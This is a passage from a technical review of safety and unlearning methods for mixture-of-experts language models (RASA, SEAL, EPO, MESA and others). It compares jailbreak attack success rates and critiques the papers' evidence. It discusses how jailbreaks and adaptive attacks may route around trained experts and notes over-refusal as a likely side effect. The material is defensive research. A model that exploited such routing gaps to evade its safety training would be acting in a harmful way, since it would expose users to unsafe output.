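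Transfer to new harmful requests was much better. Liang and colleagues tested OLMoE on StrongReject, whose harmful requests do not overlap with those used in training. After training on the mixture, harmlessness was 0.99 on obfuscated text, 0.97 on nested fiction and 0.87 on persuasion. OLMoE seems to have learned to refuse familiar forms of jailbreak regardless of the request inside them. This would be a problem if it also refuses harmless requests in those forms. XSTest does not test for this because its harmless prompts are plain questions, but harmless requests rewritten as fiction or obfuscated text could.

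These scores depend slightly on the judge. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the main results, scored the harmlessness of the OLMoE model trained on the mixture at 0.98 to 1.00, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it at 0.93 to 0.96. That gap is about as large as RASA's fall in the forced-route test, but far smaller than the fall after full fine-tuning.

RASA gave only partial protection in multi-turn conversations. On jailbreak conversations prewritten by people, a version of RASA trained on such conversations raised harmlessness from 0.18 to 0.68 in OLMoE and from 0.06 to 0.76 in Qwen. A multi-agent attack that adapted to the model's replies was harder to resist. The original OLMoE never gave a harmless response to it, standard RASA reached a harmlessness of 0.20, and a version that used the whole conversation to select experts reached 0.45 to 0.55.

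Liang and colleagues tested models up to Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters, but none on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. After full fine-tuning, forcing Mixtral to use its original routes lowered its harmlessness by about 0.4, much as in OLMoE, and RASA reached at least 0.97 on the mixture. They leave open whether the remaining failures in adaptive conversations happen because the model routes around the repaired experts or because the repair is too weak. Recording the routes in the failed conversations would help show which. If the repaired experts ran about as often in those conversations as they do when the model refuses, avoiding them would not explain the failures.

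## What happens when DPO is applied only to chosen experts?

RASA trained chosen experts to copy refusals, without comparing good answers with bad ones. SEAL, a method from Meng and colleagues, instead runs DPO on the shared experts of an MoE model and freezes everything else. In one model, they also ran the same training on selected routed experts. That comparison is the most direct evidence on whether it matters which experts a preference loss trains.

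### Why start with shared experts?

A shared expert runs on every token, so rewording a request cannot bypass it, and it should get the strongest training signal. Meng and colleagues add that shared experts are a small part of the network, and that training only them does not change the weights of the routed experts, which hold most of the specialised knowledge.

They also checked whether shared experts contain neurons, or internal units, related to safety. They measured how much each neuron's average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and counted a neuron as safety-critical if this difference was more than two standard deviations above the average for its expert. Shared experts had a lower density of these neurons than routed experts, at 0.63 times the routed density in Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.86 times in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 0.88 times in DeepSeekMoE-16B and 0.89 times in GLM-4.7-Flash,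 a 30-billion-parameter model.

These ratios are weak evidence about refusal because the threshold is relative to each expert's own neurons. If every difference in one expert were ten times as large, the same neurons would pass. The test will find a few percent of neurons in almost any expert, regardless of how much it contributes to refusal. The main argument for shared experts is that they always run.

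### What SEAL trains

Each expert has three weight matrices. SEAL freezes each matrix $W$ of a shared expert and adds the product $BA$ of two thin trainable matrices, so the expert uses $W + BA$. Each matrix in Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert has 11.5 million entries, while its two thin matrices have about 0.5 million in total at rank 64. Adapters on all three matrices in all 24 layers have 35.4 million parameters, or 0.25% of the model. In Qwen3.5, whose shared expert is much narrower, they make up 0.06%.

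Meng and colleagues trained these adapters with $\beta = 0.1$ for three epochs on 41,251 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between safe and unsafe answers. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, which serves as the DPO reference, so the trainer doesn't need a second copy in memory.

A variant, SEAL++, tries to protect the safety-critical neurons that the model already has. It adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

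$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \big\lVert B_m A_m (I - C_m)\big\rVert_F^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

$M$ is the set of adapted modules. $C_m$ is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each safety-critical neuron and 1 for every other neuron, so multiplying by $I - C_m$ keeps only the safety-critical neurons' columns. The norm adds up the squares of the remaining entries. In the matrix that maps an expert's result back to the hidden state, each column holds one neuron's contribution, and the penalty discourages DPO from changing the safety-critical columns. An appendix describes the same term using a 32-dimensional subspace instead of the list of neurons, so the exact penalty is unclear.

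### Results on four models

The table gives attack success rates in percent, measured on 720 harmful requests and 720 jailbreaks. The third row for each model gives the rate after fine-tuning the finished model on 300 harmful examples. Capability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | Original model | SEAL | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Harmful requests | 27.5 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
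| | Jailbreaks | 66.4 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| | After harmful fine-tuning | 86.9 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| | Capability | 49.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | Harmful requests | 61.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| | Jailbreaks | 70.1 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| | After harmful fine-tuning | 94.1 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| | Capability | 43.9 | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Harmful requests | 20.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| | Jailbreaks | 53.6 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
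| | After harmful fine-tuning | 77.8 | 48.9 | 58.5 |
| | Capability | 61.5 | 60.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Harmful requests | 5.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| | Jailbreaks | 31.9 | 24.0 | 22.8 |
| | After harmful fine-tuning | 53.2 | 47.1 | 33.8 |
| | Capability | 69.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

Both versions lowered every rate. Jailbreaks still succeeded often, but their success rates fell by 8 to 23 points even though the training data contained no set of jailbreaks like those in the test, so the training did transfer to new kinds of jailbreak. RASA reached near-perfect scores on the kinds of jailbreak it trained on but mostly failed to improve on the others.

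The comparison includes no model trained with DPO on the whole network using the same pairs, so it does not show that restricting DPO to shared experts is better. DeepSeekMoE answered 61% of plain harmful requests before the DPO training, so almost any competent safety training would have helped it.

The evaluation also doesn't test for over-refusal. The five benchmarks cover school mathematics, general knowledge, science questions, common misconceptions and facts about lesser-known subjects. A model could keep its scores on all of these and still refuse harmless questions about medicines or locks. Over-refusal was the main drawback when Liang and colleagues trained random experts, so it is the most likely side effect here, and a low ASR doesn't rule it out.

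The capability average also obscures a small decline on most of the benchmarks. With SEAL++, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, rose by 2 to 9 points, while the average of the other four benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These figures are rough, because the original GLM model averages 61.5 in one of the paper's tables and 58.5 in another, a bigger gap than any change in the average that SEAL produced.

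The added penalty in SEAL++ made little difference. Of the 12 pairs of attack success rates in the table, ten differ by 2.5 points or less. The two large differences both occur after harmful fine-tuning, and they are in opposite directions. In shorter runs on Qwen1.5-MoE, Meng and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10 and saw almost no change in safety or capability. They present this as robustness, but it may instead mean that the penalty has little effect. In GLM, the safety-critical neurons before and after training overlapped less with SEAL++ than with SEAL, although the penalty is meant to preserve them. The penalty restrains the adapters' weights, but a neuron's activation also depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

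### When shared-expert training backfires

Meng and colleagues also disabled safety-critical neurons in the routed experts and repeated the test. If SEAL had put enough refusal into the shared experts, the model should have kept refusing. The table shows ASR on plain harmful requests. For disabled neurons, it gives the worst result across several settings.

| Model | Original | Original, routed neurons disabled | SEAL | SEAL, routed neurons disabled |
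|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 | 39.4 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 | 74.2 | 8.5 | 13.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 48.0 | 2.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 13.2 |

The shared experts held up well in the first two models. In GLM, SEAL helped, but its advantage over the original was proportionally much smaller than before. But in Qwen3.5 with routed neurons disabled, SEAL raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5.9% to 13.2%, and SEAL++ raised it to 15.3%. On jailbreaks with the same neurons disabled, SEAL raised the rate from 38.2% to 49.1% in Qwen3.5 and from 58.2% to 62.1% in GLM.

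Meng and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5 keeps most of its safety in the routed experts, and that training the shared expert disturbed the routing that supported it. Their own figures fit badly with the first claim, because disabling routed neurons in the original Qwen3.5 raised its ASR by only 0.1 points. Those neurons alone can't have produced much of its refusal. The model came to depend on routed neurons after SEAL trained the shared expert.

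The second half is more plausible, since training any expert can change routing in later layers even when the routers are frozen. The similarity between hidden states before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE, 0.76 to 0.78 in Qwen3.5 and 0.38 to 0.66 in GLM. The two models that changed most are the two where SEAL sometimes backfired. Comparing the experts selected before and after training would show whether routing is the reason.

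Neuron density did not predict the problem, since Qwen3.5 had a higher ratio than Qwen1.5-MoE. Meng and colleagues recommend looking instead at the size of the shared expert, which is 512 units wide in Qwen3.5 and 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Four models are too few to confirm this rule, but it makes sense that a narrow shared expert could not easily make up for eight others.

### Shared experts against routed experts

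In the central experiment, Meng and colleagues ranked the routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE by a safety score based on their activations. They then applied the same DPO training to the top three, the top ten, the shared expert, or a combination.

| Experts trained | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmful requests, neurons disabled in both kinds of expert | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 66.4 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
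| Top 3 routed | 22.2 | 66.0 | 25.9 | 48.8 |
| Top 10 routed | 18.8 | 63.7 | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| Shared (SEAL++) | 13.1 | 56.5 | 16.6 | 48.8 |
| Shared and top 3 | 8.2 | 61.8 | 4.8 | 49.3 |
| Shared and top 10 | 8.9 | 62.8 | 4.9 | 49.6 |

Training the shared expert lowered ASR on plain harmful requests by 14.4 points, compared with 5.3 points for the top three routed experts, which have roughly the same number of trainable parameters. Training the top ten routed experts, with four to five times as many parameters, lowered it by only 8.7 points. Training the shared expert and the top three together lowered it by 19.3 points, nearly the sum of their separate reductions (19.7 points).

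Training routed experts along with the shared expert gave worse results on jailbreaks. Training the shared expert alone lowered ASR to 56.5%, while adding the top three routed experts lowered it only to 61.8%. With 720 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 2.6 points if the errors are independent, so the 5.3-point gap is suggestive. Meng and colleagues do not repeat the runs with other random seeds, and differences between seeds could add further variation.

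The fading factor in the DPO loss may explain this. In joint training, the routed experts help raise the margin, so the shared expert learns less before the signal fades. This does no harm on plain requests, because the trained routed experts run there too. But if a jailbreak sends its tokens to other experts, the model loses the trained routed experts' contribution and must rely on a shared expert that learned less than it would have if trained alone. One way to test this would be to switch off the routed adapters after joint training and evaluate the shared ones by themselves.

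Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison with KTO, which trains on single answers labeled good or bad rather than on pairs. ASR on harmful requests was 11.7% after training the shared expert and 24.6% after training routed experts with a matched number of parameters. The shared expert's advantage therefore isn't specific to DPO.

Their explanation is that routed experts receive weaker gradients. The appendix they cite plots the DPO margin, which ended at 5.3 for the shared expert and 3.3 for the top three routed ones. But the margin is an outcome of training, and experts that seldom run, small gate weights, or a poor choice of experts could all lower it. The smaller margin even implies a stronger training signal late in the routed run, because DPO scales each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is 0.036 at a margin of 3.3 and 0.005 at 5.3, so by then it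 was about seven times larger for a typical pair in the routed run.

A large margin doesn't guarantee changed behaviour either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a DPO run on an earlier version in which the margin reached 1.0 and the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly. The answers it wrote still did not change. This can happen because the margin measures change relative to the reference model. If a model starts out $e^{20}$ times more likely to write the harmful answer than the refusal, a margin of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ still leaves the harmful answer $e^{10}$ times more likely.

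### Are shared experts necessary?

Meng and colleagues conclude from these runs that training the shared experts is both sufficient and necessary. "Sufficient" is somewhat too strong, since the model still answers 13% of harmful requests and more than half of jailbreaks. The evidence for "necessary" comes from the column where neurons in both kinds of expert are disabled. There, the runs that trained only routed experts did no better than the original model.

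The results with neurons disabled are hard to interpret. Disabling neurons only in routed experts raised the original model's attack success rate (ASR) to 39.4%, but disabling neurons in both routed and shared experts left it at 26.3%, slightly below the rate with no neurons disabled. The judge counts off-topic text as a failed attack, so disabling both may have lowered the ASR by making the model write less usable text. With all neurons active, training the top ten routed experts achieved 60% of the ASR reduction that training the shared expert did.

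The choice of model also favours the shared expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared expert is as wide as the four routed experts active for each token combined, so it makes up half of the feed-forward width that runs per token. In Qwen3.5, it would make up a ninth if all the experts are equally wide.

Matching the number of trainable parameters doesn't make up for this. The router selects 4 of 60 experts for each token, so an average routed expert runs on 6.7% of tokens. If the top ten in each layer ran at that rate, the trained experts active on a token would have, on average, about a sixth of the shared expert's width. A safety-based ranking may pick experts that run more often on harmful requests, which would narrow the gap. Meng and colleagues could have matched the shared expert's trained width on every token only by training all 60 routed experts in each layer. Rank-2 adapters would do this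 with fewer parameters than SEAL uses. Without that run, we can't tell whether shared experts are special or the routed runs trained too little of the width active on each token.

Meng and colleagues rank experts by a safety score averaged across layers, and judging by their parameter counts, "top three" means three experts in each of the 24 layers. If they averaged over experts with the same number, the ranking is close to arbitrary, because expert 17 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 17 in the next. Training three random experts per layer would have shown how much the ranking contributed.

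MoE models do not always need shared experts to learn to refuse. Training routed experts with RASA taught OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B to refuse, and neither model has shared experts. SEAL cannot help models without shared experts, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge for Mixtral.

Their abstract also overstates what they tested. They claim that combining SEAL with router-level defences lowers ASR to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router-level defence alone, but later they leave such combinations to future work. The numbers match the runs above, which did not change the router. With neurons disabled in both kinds of expert, ASR in those runs was 25.9% when the top three routed experts were trained and 4.8% when the shared expert was trained as well.

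### Preferences between sets of experts

A preference loss can also train the router without changing the experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Expert Preference Optimization (EPO) in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. EPO's preferences are between sets of experts for a single token, and no human supplies them.

Yoon and colleagues first tested how well a router selects experts, using mathematics solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written and they had verified as correct. At each token, they tried 32 other sets of eight experts in the last layer and measured the probability each set gave to the solution's next token. On most tokens, the choice of experts made little difference. On the 6.9% of tokens where the alternatives gave the correct token an average probability of 50% or less, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pick.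 The best alternative raised the correct token's average probability from 40.2% to 60.6%. Picking the best of 32 sets after seeing the answer exaggerates what a better router could achieve, but the router's selections were clearly poor on these tokens.

The router's ordinary gradient cannot correct this, because it carries no information about unselected experts. EPO gets that information by running a sample of them. On each hard token, the set that the router selects now becomes the rejected set $R^-$. If any sampled set makes the right word more likely, the best one becomes the preferred set $R^+$. The loss is

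$$\ell = -\Delta \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(R^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(R^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi(R\mid x)$ is the product of the router's softmax scores for the experts in the set, and $\Delta$ is the improvement in the log-probability of the right word. Experts in both sets cancel out. If the two sets share six of their eight experts, the loss raises the scores of the two that only the better set contains and lowers the scores of the two it replaces.

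Yoon and colleagues trained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model, on about 2,000 solutions. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B then solved slightly more competition problems for most of the attempt counts tested. They describe the result as a minimal check that the router can reach better routes. It is less clear how the gain arises, since on identical text the average probability of the right word on the hardest tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0% with the new router, although the set of tokens that counts as hardest also changes with the router.

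EPO does not test refusals, so its relevance to safety is indirect. It shows that a DPO-style loss can train a router to prefer certain experts while the experts stay fixed. Using EPO with refusals as the target text would deliberately produce an alignment shortcut. Unlike Liang and colleagues' router-only training, it would reward refusal directly, and so show how much refusal a model can gain from rerouting alone. *MESA* trains the router and experts together, so it cannot separate their effects.

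### Preference losses that make experts forget

Preference-style losses on chosen routed experts also appear in work on unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO with the preferred answer removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid q)}\right)\right].$$

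*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this and three other losses to a single routed expert, the one in the whole model with the highest average gate score on the text to be forgotten. It also trained the router in that expert's layer, with an extra term that keeps the expert selected. On Qwen1.5-MoE, whole-network NPO lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 41.9% to 34.5%, and accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 59.8% to 46.1%. Training one expert lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions further, to 32.0%, and reduced MMLU accuracy less, to 54.7%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training one expert instead of the whole network brought a smaller improvement.

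Whole-network unlearning did more damage because, as training went on, the model used fewer of the experts it had originally used on the text to be forgotten. Their replacements then received the unlearning updates, although they did not hold the knowledge to be removed. This shift happened even with frozen routers. Liang and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in safety training.

Zhuang and colleagues also found that training shared experts did more damage to the model's general ability. At about the same level of forgetting in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy on MMLU was 51.0% after they trained one routed expert, 46.5% after six in the same layer, and 35.5% after one routed expert and four shared ones. SEAL trained every shared expert with hardly any loss of capability. The difference may come from the task. Zhuang and colleagues used gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the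 unwanted text without limit, and shared experts take part in everything the model writes. DPO's training signal fades, and a model can learn to refuse a request without forgetting anything.

Training one expert may not be enough to remove knowledge spread across several experts. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected every expert that ran unusually often on the text to be forgotten. They then trained either all of Qwen1.5-MoE or only the selected experts, using the same loss, which combines gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten with ordinary training on text the model should retain. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to about the 25% expected from guessing in both cases, but MMLU accuracy was 23.0% after whole-network training and 57.3% after training only the selected experts.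 Whole-network NPO also reduced MMLU accuracy to guessing level. When the goal is forgetting, training only selected routed experts can therefore preserve abilities that whole-network training destroys.

According to Xie and colleagues, selecting experts isn't enough because training on ordinary text protects an expert only if the router sends that text to it. The experts that run most on hazardous text may rarely run on the ordinary dataset. Xie and colleagues therefore gave more weight to ordinary tokens that pass through the selected experts, which raised MMLU accuracy further, to 58.2%.

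The same gap could cause over-refusal when routed experts are trained on harmful requests. If an expert handles chemistry and the harmless examples are all about cooking and travel, it gets no training in answering harmless chemistry questions. The remedy is to include harmless requests that are routed to the same experts. A shared expert has the advantage, which Meng and colleagues do not mention, of running on every harmless example. It still needs harmless examples close enough to the harmful ones to learn the difference.

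## Can refusal be spread across many experts, or all of them?

Training a few chosen experts leaves the others unchanged, and a new jailbreak may activate them. A developer could instead train refusal into so many experts that any set the router selects includes some of them. The developer would then not have to decide which experts matter, a question on which frequency counts, gradients and removal tests give different results.

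### How many experts would be enough?

If a share $f$ of the experts in each layer supports refusal and the router draws eight at random, the probability that at least one of the eight supports refusal is $1-(1-f)^8$. The table also gives the probability that at least three do.

| Share of experts that support refusal | At least one of eight | At least three of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.6% |
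| 10% | 57% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 83% | 20% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 86% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If one selected expert is enough to produce a refusal, training half of the experts would be almost as good as training all of them, provided the router selected at random. In practice, its selections depend heavily on topic. If the 20% of experts that support refusal all specialise in chemistry, coverage could be complete for chemistry and zero for fraud. People also reword jailbreaks and keep the versions that work. With 20% of experts supporting refusal, 17% of random selections in a layer contain none of them, so ten rewordings with independent routes would produce at least one such selection 84% of the time.

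One supporting expert may also be too few to cause a refusal, since it could have a gate weight of 0.02 while the other seven favour answering. The assumption that one is enough looks even less realistic across a whole network. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 expert runs per token, so if 5% of its experts supported refusal, the chance of a token reaching none of them would be about three in a billion. Yet *SAFEX* found that this model refused only 45.2% of jailbreaks. Reaching a single supporting expert is evidently not enough, unless such experts are much rarer than 5% or jailbreaks are very effective at avoiding them.

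The same arithmetic applies to over-refusal. If any one expert could trigger a refusal, and each did so wrongly on 1% of harmless tokens, a layer of eight would raise a false alarm on 7.7% of those tokens. If at least three had to agree, the rate would be about 0.005%, provided their errors were independent. They would not be independent in practice, because the same alarming word can cause errors in several experts at once. Requiring agreement would still reduce false alarms, but many more experts would need to be trained to refuse, so the case for training most experts is stronger if refusal works this way.

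### Which experts can take on refusal?

*MESA* is the most detailed attempt to spread refusal across experts. Sun, Huang and colleagues tried to find the experts that could learn refusal with the least damage. They ranked experts by how often the router selected them on safety data and on general data, then fine-tuned groups from the top and bottom of each ranking.

Training the experts most active on safety data did little harm to general ability, but it also brought limited safety gains, sometimes smaller than those from training less active groups. Sun and colleagues attribute the limited gains to these experts already being well aligned. Training experts that were rarely active on safety data reduced general ability much more. The pattern was similar under the general ranking, where safety training did little harm when applied to the most active experts but serious damage when applied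 to the least active.

Sun and colleagues therefore prefer moderately used experts. They rank all experts on a mixture of safety and general data, with $r = 0$ for the most used and $r = 100$ for the least used, and give each a cost:

$$C(r) = \frac{1}{(r+\alpha)(100-r)^2}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ keeps the penalty on the busiest experts from becoming too large. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, $\alpha$ is 20 and the penalty is lowest at $r = 20$. The penalty is 1.3 times that minimum for the most used expert, 1.5 times for an expert in the middle, and about 23 times for one at $r = 90$. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, $\alpha$ is 10 and the penalty is lowest at a rank of about 27.

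The formula is a modelling choice that Sun and colleagues derive from assumptions about how suitability falls off at each end of the ranking. They call its asymmetric shape a structural necessity. Qwen scored 98.5% on one jailbreak benchmark with this formula, and between 92.5% and 94.5% with a symmetric curve or either of two curves that always favoured busier experts. These results support the chosen shape, but all three alternatives still scored above the original model's 88%.

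### Selecting the experts and redirecting the router

MESA turns these costs into a selection with optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Here the quantity is each expert's share of the routing. A KL penalty keeps the new shares close to the old ones. Before a final adjustment that makes the totals match, each expert's value is

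$$P_i\,e^{-C_i/\epsilon},$$

where $P_i$ is how often the expert currently runs and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two experts run equally often and one costs $\epsilon$ more, its value is 2.7 times smaller. An expert that almost never runs gets a low value even if it is cheap. MESA then trains the experts with the highest values, 15% of them in DeepSeek and 10% in Qwen, where 10% is about 614 experts.

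Changing the experts does not ensure that harmful requests reach them, so MESA also trains the routers. For each harmful request, it takes the original model's routing probabilities and applies the same formula to obtain a target that favours cheaper experts. For a general request, it sets every cost to zero, which makes the target equal to the original routing. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(x)\,\|\,P_\phi(x)\big),$$

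where $\pi^*$ is the target, $P_\phi$ is the current routing and $\gamma$ is 1 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Qwen. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. MESA has no preference loss, so its results show where to train refusal more than they show what DPO would do there.

MESA also trains far fewer than all of the experts. If the router chose experts at random, training 10% of them would give a 57% chance that a layer of Qwen ran at least one trained expert. MESA relies on the router to select trained experts more often than that, including on jailbreaks unlike its training data.

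### Do the theorems rule out rarely used experts?

Sun and colleagues support their preference for busier experts with two theorems. The first concerns how much a router must change to select a rare expert. In this theorem, the smallest change in router parameters that shifts the routing by a fixed amount is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability the router gives the expert. An expert with a hundredth of the probability would need ten times the change.

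The proof approximates the KL divergence by a quadratic, which is accurate only for small changes, and making a very rare expert common is a large change. In a standard router, raising a probability from $p$ to $q$ means raising the expert's score by

$$\log\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}.$$

Raising an expert's routing probability from 1% to 5% takes a logit increase of 1.7, and raising it from 0.01% to 5% takes 6.3. For a hidden state of length 1, the router's parameters have to move by only the same amounts. The theorem's formula gives a minimum of about 32 for the second case, which is five times what is enough. Sun and colleagues also mention this logarithmic barrier, but treat the square-root term as dominant. Rare experts are harder to bring into use, but much less so than the theorem implies.

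The second theorem limits how much general ability the model can lose when training changes expert $i$ by $\Delta\theta_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert^2\,\bar{p}_i\,\Lambda_i.$$

Here $\bar{p}_i$ is how often the expert runs, and $\Lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the expert's parameters move away from their trained values. On its own, this formula favours training rare experts, because a small $\bar{p}_i$ makes the limit small. Sun and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that curvature grows as $\bar{p}_i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ above 1 (a different $\gamma$ from the one in the loss).

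They do not measure that exponent, which determines whether rarely used experts carry more or less risk than frequently used ones. If one expert runs a tenth as often as another, an exponent of 1.5 makes its curvature 32 times higher and its risk 3.2 times higher, while an exponent of 0.5 makes its risk about a third of the other's. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the damage, so a high limit does not mean that the damage will occur.

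The fine-tuning tests are therefore better evidence that rarely used experts are fragile than the theorems are. Even in those tests, some of the damage may have come from disturbed routing rather than from the experts' weights.

### MESA against whole-network training

Sun and colleagues compared MESA with four other methods. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO trained the whole network. STAIR first fine-tuned it on answers with reasoning steps, then applied DPO using 30,000 preference pairs. Their version of the *SAFEX* method trained LoRA adapters on only the 15 most activated experts. The table gives the share of safe responses on two sets of jailbreaks, Strata and WildJailbreak, and accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems. Higher is better on all three.

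| Training | DeepSeek: Strata | DeepSeek: WildJailbreak | DeepSeek: GSM8K | Qwen: Strata | Qwen: WildJailbreak | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 43.4 | 55.95 | 88.0 | 75.3 | 96.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0 | 77.7 | 16.15 | 88.5 | 95.0 | 65.58 |
| GRPO | 64.0 | 44.1 | 59.06 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 96.36 |
| STAIR, before DPO | 92.5 | 77.9 | 16.38 | 94.0 | 62.65 | 93.78 |
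| STAIR, after DPO | 93.0 | 83.6 | 15.54 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 93.40 |
| *SAFEX* method | 81.0 | 64.0 | 63.46 | 91.0 | 96.35 | 96.13 |
| MESA | 95.0 | 90.9 | 66.11 | 99.0 | 97.65 | 96.44 |

The paper's introduction gives MESA's Strata score on DeepSeek as 90.9%, but the results tables list that figure under WildJailbreak and give 95% for Strata. The tables are almost certainly right, because the introduction's figures for the other methods also match the WildJailbreak column. A later passage compares GRPO's 64% on Strata with 77.7% for supervised fine-tuning, but 77.7% is also a WildJailbreak score. Supervised fine-tuning scored 92% on Strata, so GRPO trailed it by even more than the passage suggests.

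On DeepSeek, MESA clearly had the best combination of safety and ability. But STAIR's low GSM8K score is poor evidence against DPO, because accuracy had already dropped from 55.95% to 16.38% before DPO began. DPO itself lowered accuracy by less than one more point and raised the WildJailbreak score by 5.7. None of the methods changed DeepSeek's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by more than half a point, so the damage seems to affect the model's ability to write worked solutions more than the knowledge behind them.

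Whole-network training did much better on Qwen, so treating an MoE model like a dense one does not always reduce its abilities. GRPO came within about three points of MESA on both sets of jailbreaks and matched it on GSM8K. On MBPP+, a programming benchmark, Qwen scored 75.6% before training, 76.0% after GRPO and 69.4% after MESA.

The *SAFEX* results on Qwen are some evidence against the idea that refusal needs to be spread across many experts. Training 15 experts gave nearly the same WildJailbreak score as training about 614, although it did worse on Strata. On DeepSeek, MESA did better by 27 points. How widely refusal needs to be spread may depend on how well the model refuses before this training.

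These comparisons are all rough because the training settings differed. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for GRPO, $2\times10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning and $10^{-4}$ for MESA. GRPO's results come from a checkpoint after 90 steps, compared with 500 for the other two. When Sun and colleagues repeated MESA on DeepSeek using three different data samples to rank the experts, the WildJailbreak score averaged 93.6% with a standard deviation of 3.0, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence of a real difference.

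### What protected the model's abilities?

Sun and colleagues also trained parts of the method separately, including one run that changed every expert.

| What they trained | DeepSeek: WildJailbreak | DeepSeek: GSM8K | Qwen: WildJailbreak | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routers only | 60.2 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| All experts | 83.0 | 8.3 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| Selected experts | 76.2 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 36.7 |
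| Selected experts and routers | 83.1 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 49.2 |
| The same with the routing loss (MESA) | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

Training all experts made both models safer but much worse at math. On DeepSeek, training only the selected experts avoided most of that damage. On Qwen it helped little, raising GSM8K accuracy only from 31.2% to 36.7%. Adding the routing loss helped Qwen far more, raising accuracy from 49.2% to 96.4% with the same experts trained.

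Qwen may have begun routing mathematics prompts away from the experts they needed, which can happen even when the routers are frozen. The routing loss would correct this. If this is the reason, the loss might also protect a model whose experts are all being trained, but Sun and colleagues do not report that combination. Their objective also trains the experts only on safety data and uses the general data only for the routers. The run on all experts therefore tests a harsh version of the idea, in which every expert is trained without helpful answers to harmless requests.

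Optimal transport matters less than the paper's framing suggests. In DeepSeek, selecting experts from the middle of the ranking gave 59.0% on GSM8K and 79.2% on WildJailbreak, compared with 61.0% and 83.1% for optimal transport without the routing loss. In Qwen, optimal transport had a larger advantage on GSM8K (49.2% against 39.7%), but the WildJailbreak scores were almost equal.

Training only the routers, an alignment shortcut that leaves every expert unchanged, produced 35% of MESA's gain on WildJailbreak in DeepSeek and 41% in Qwen. But on Strata it lowered Qwen's safety score from 88% to 78%.

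### Did refusal really spread?

After MESA training, the experts most active on jailbreaks overlapped less with those most active on jailbreaks before training, and more with those used for programming tasks. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that safety is now spread over more experts. The change in overlap shows that the model routes jailbreaks differently, but not that the experts it now uses support refusal.

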